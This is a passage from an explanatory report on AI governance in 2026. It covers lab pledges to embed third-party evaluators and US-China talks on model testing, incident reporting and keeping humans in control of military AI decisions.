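In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory might be able to follow a training run as it happens, which is much better than reconstructing it afterwards. But they made these promises during a debate about the pace of AI development, not about what models know of people.

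An agreement between rival states would probably depend most on the United States and China, whose governments agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the talks' aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and opening a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

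The exchange on testing is the most promising opening for technical models. Experts from both countries could compare ways to detect theory of mind without showing each other any weights. A binding agreement seems much further off. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, not comprehensive rules. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. At the Shenzhen summit, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
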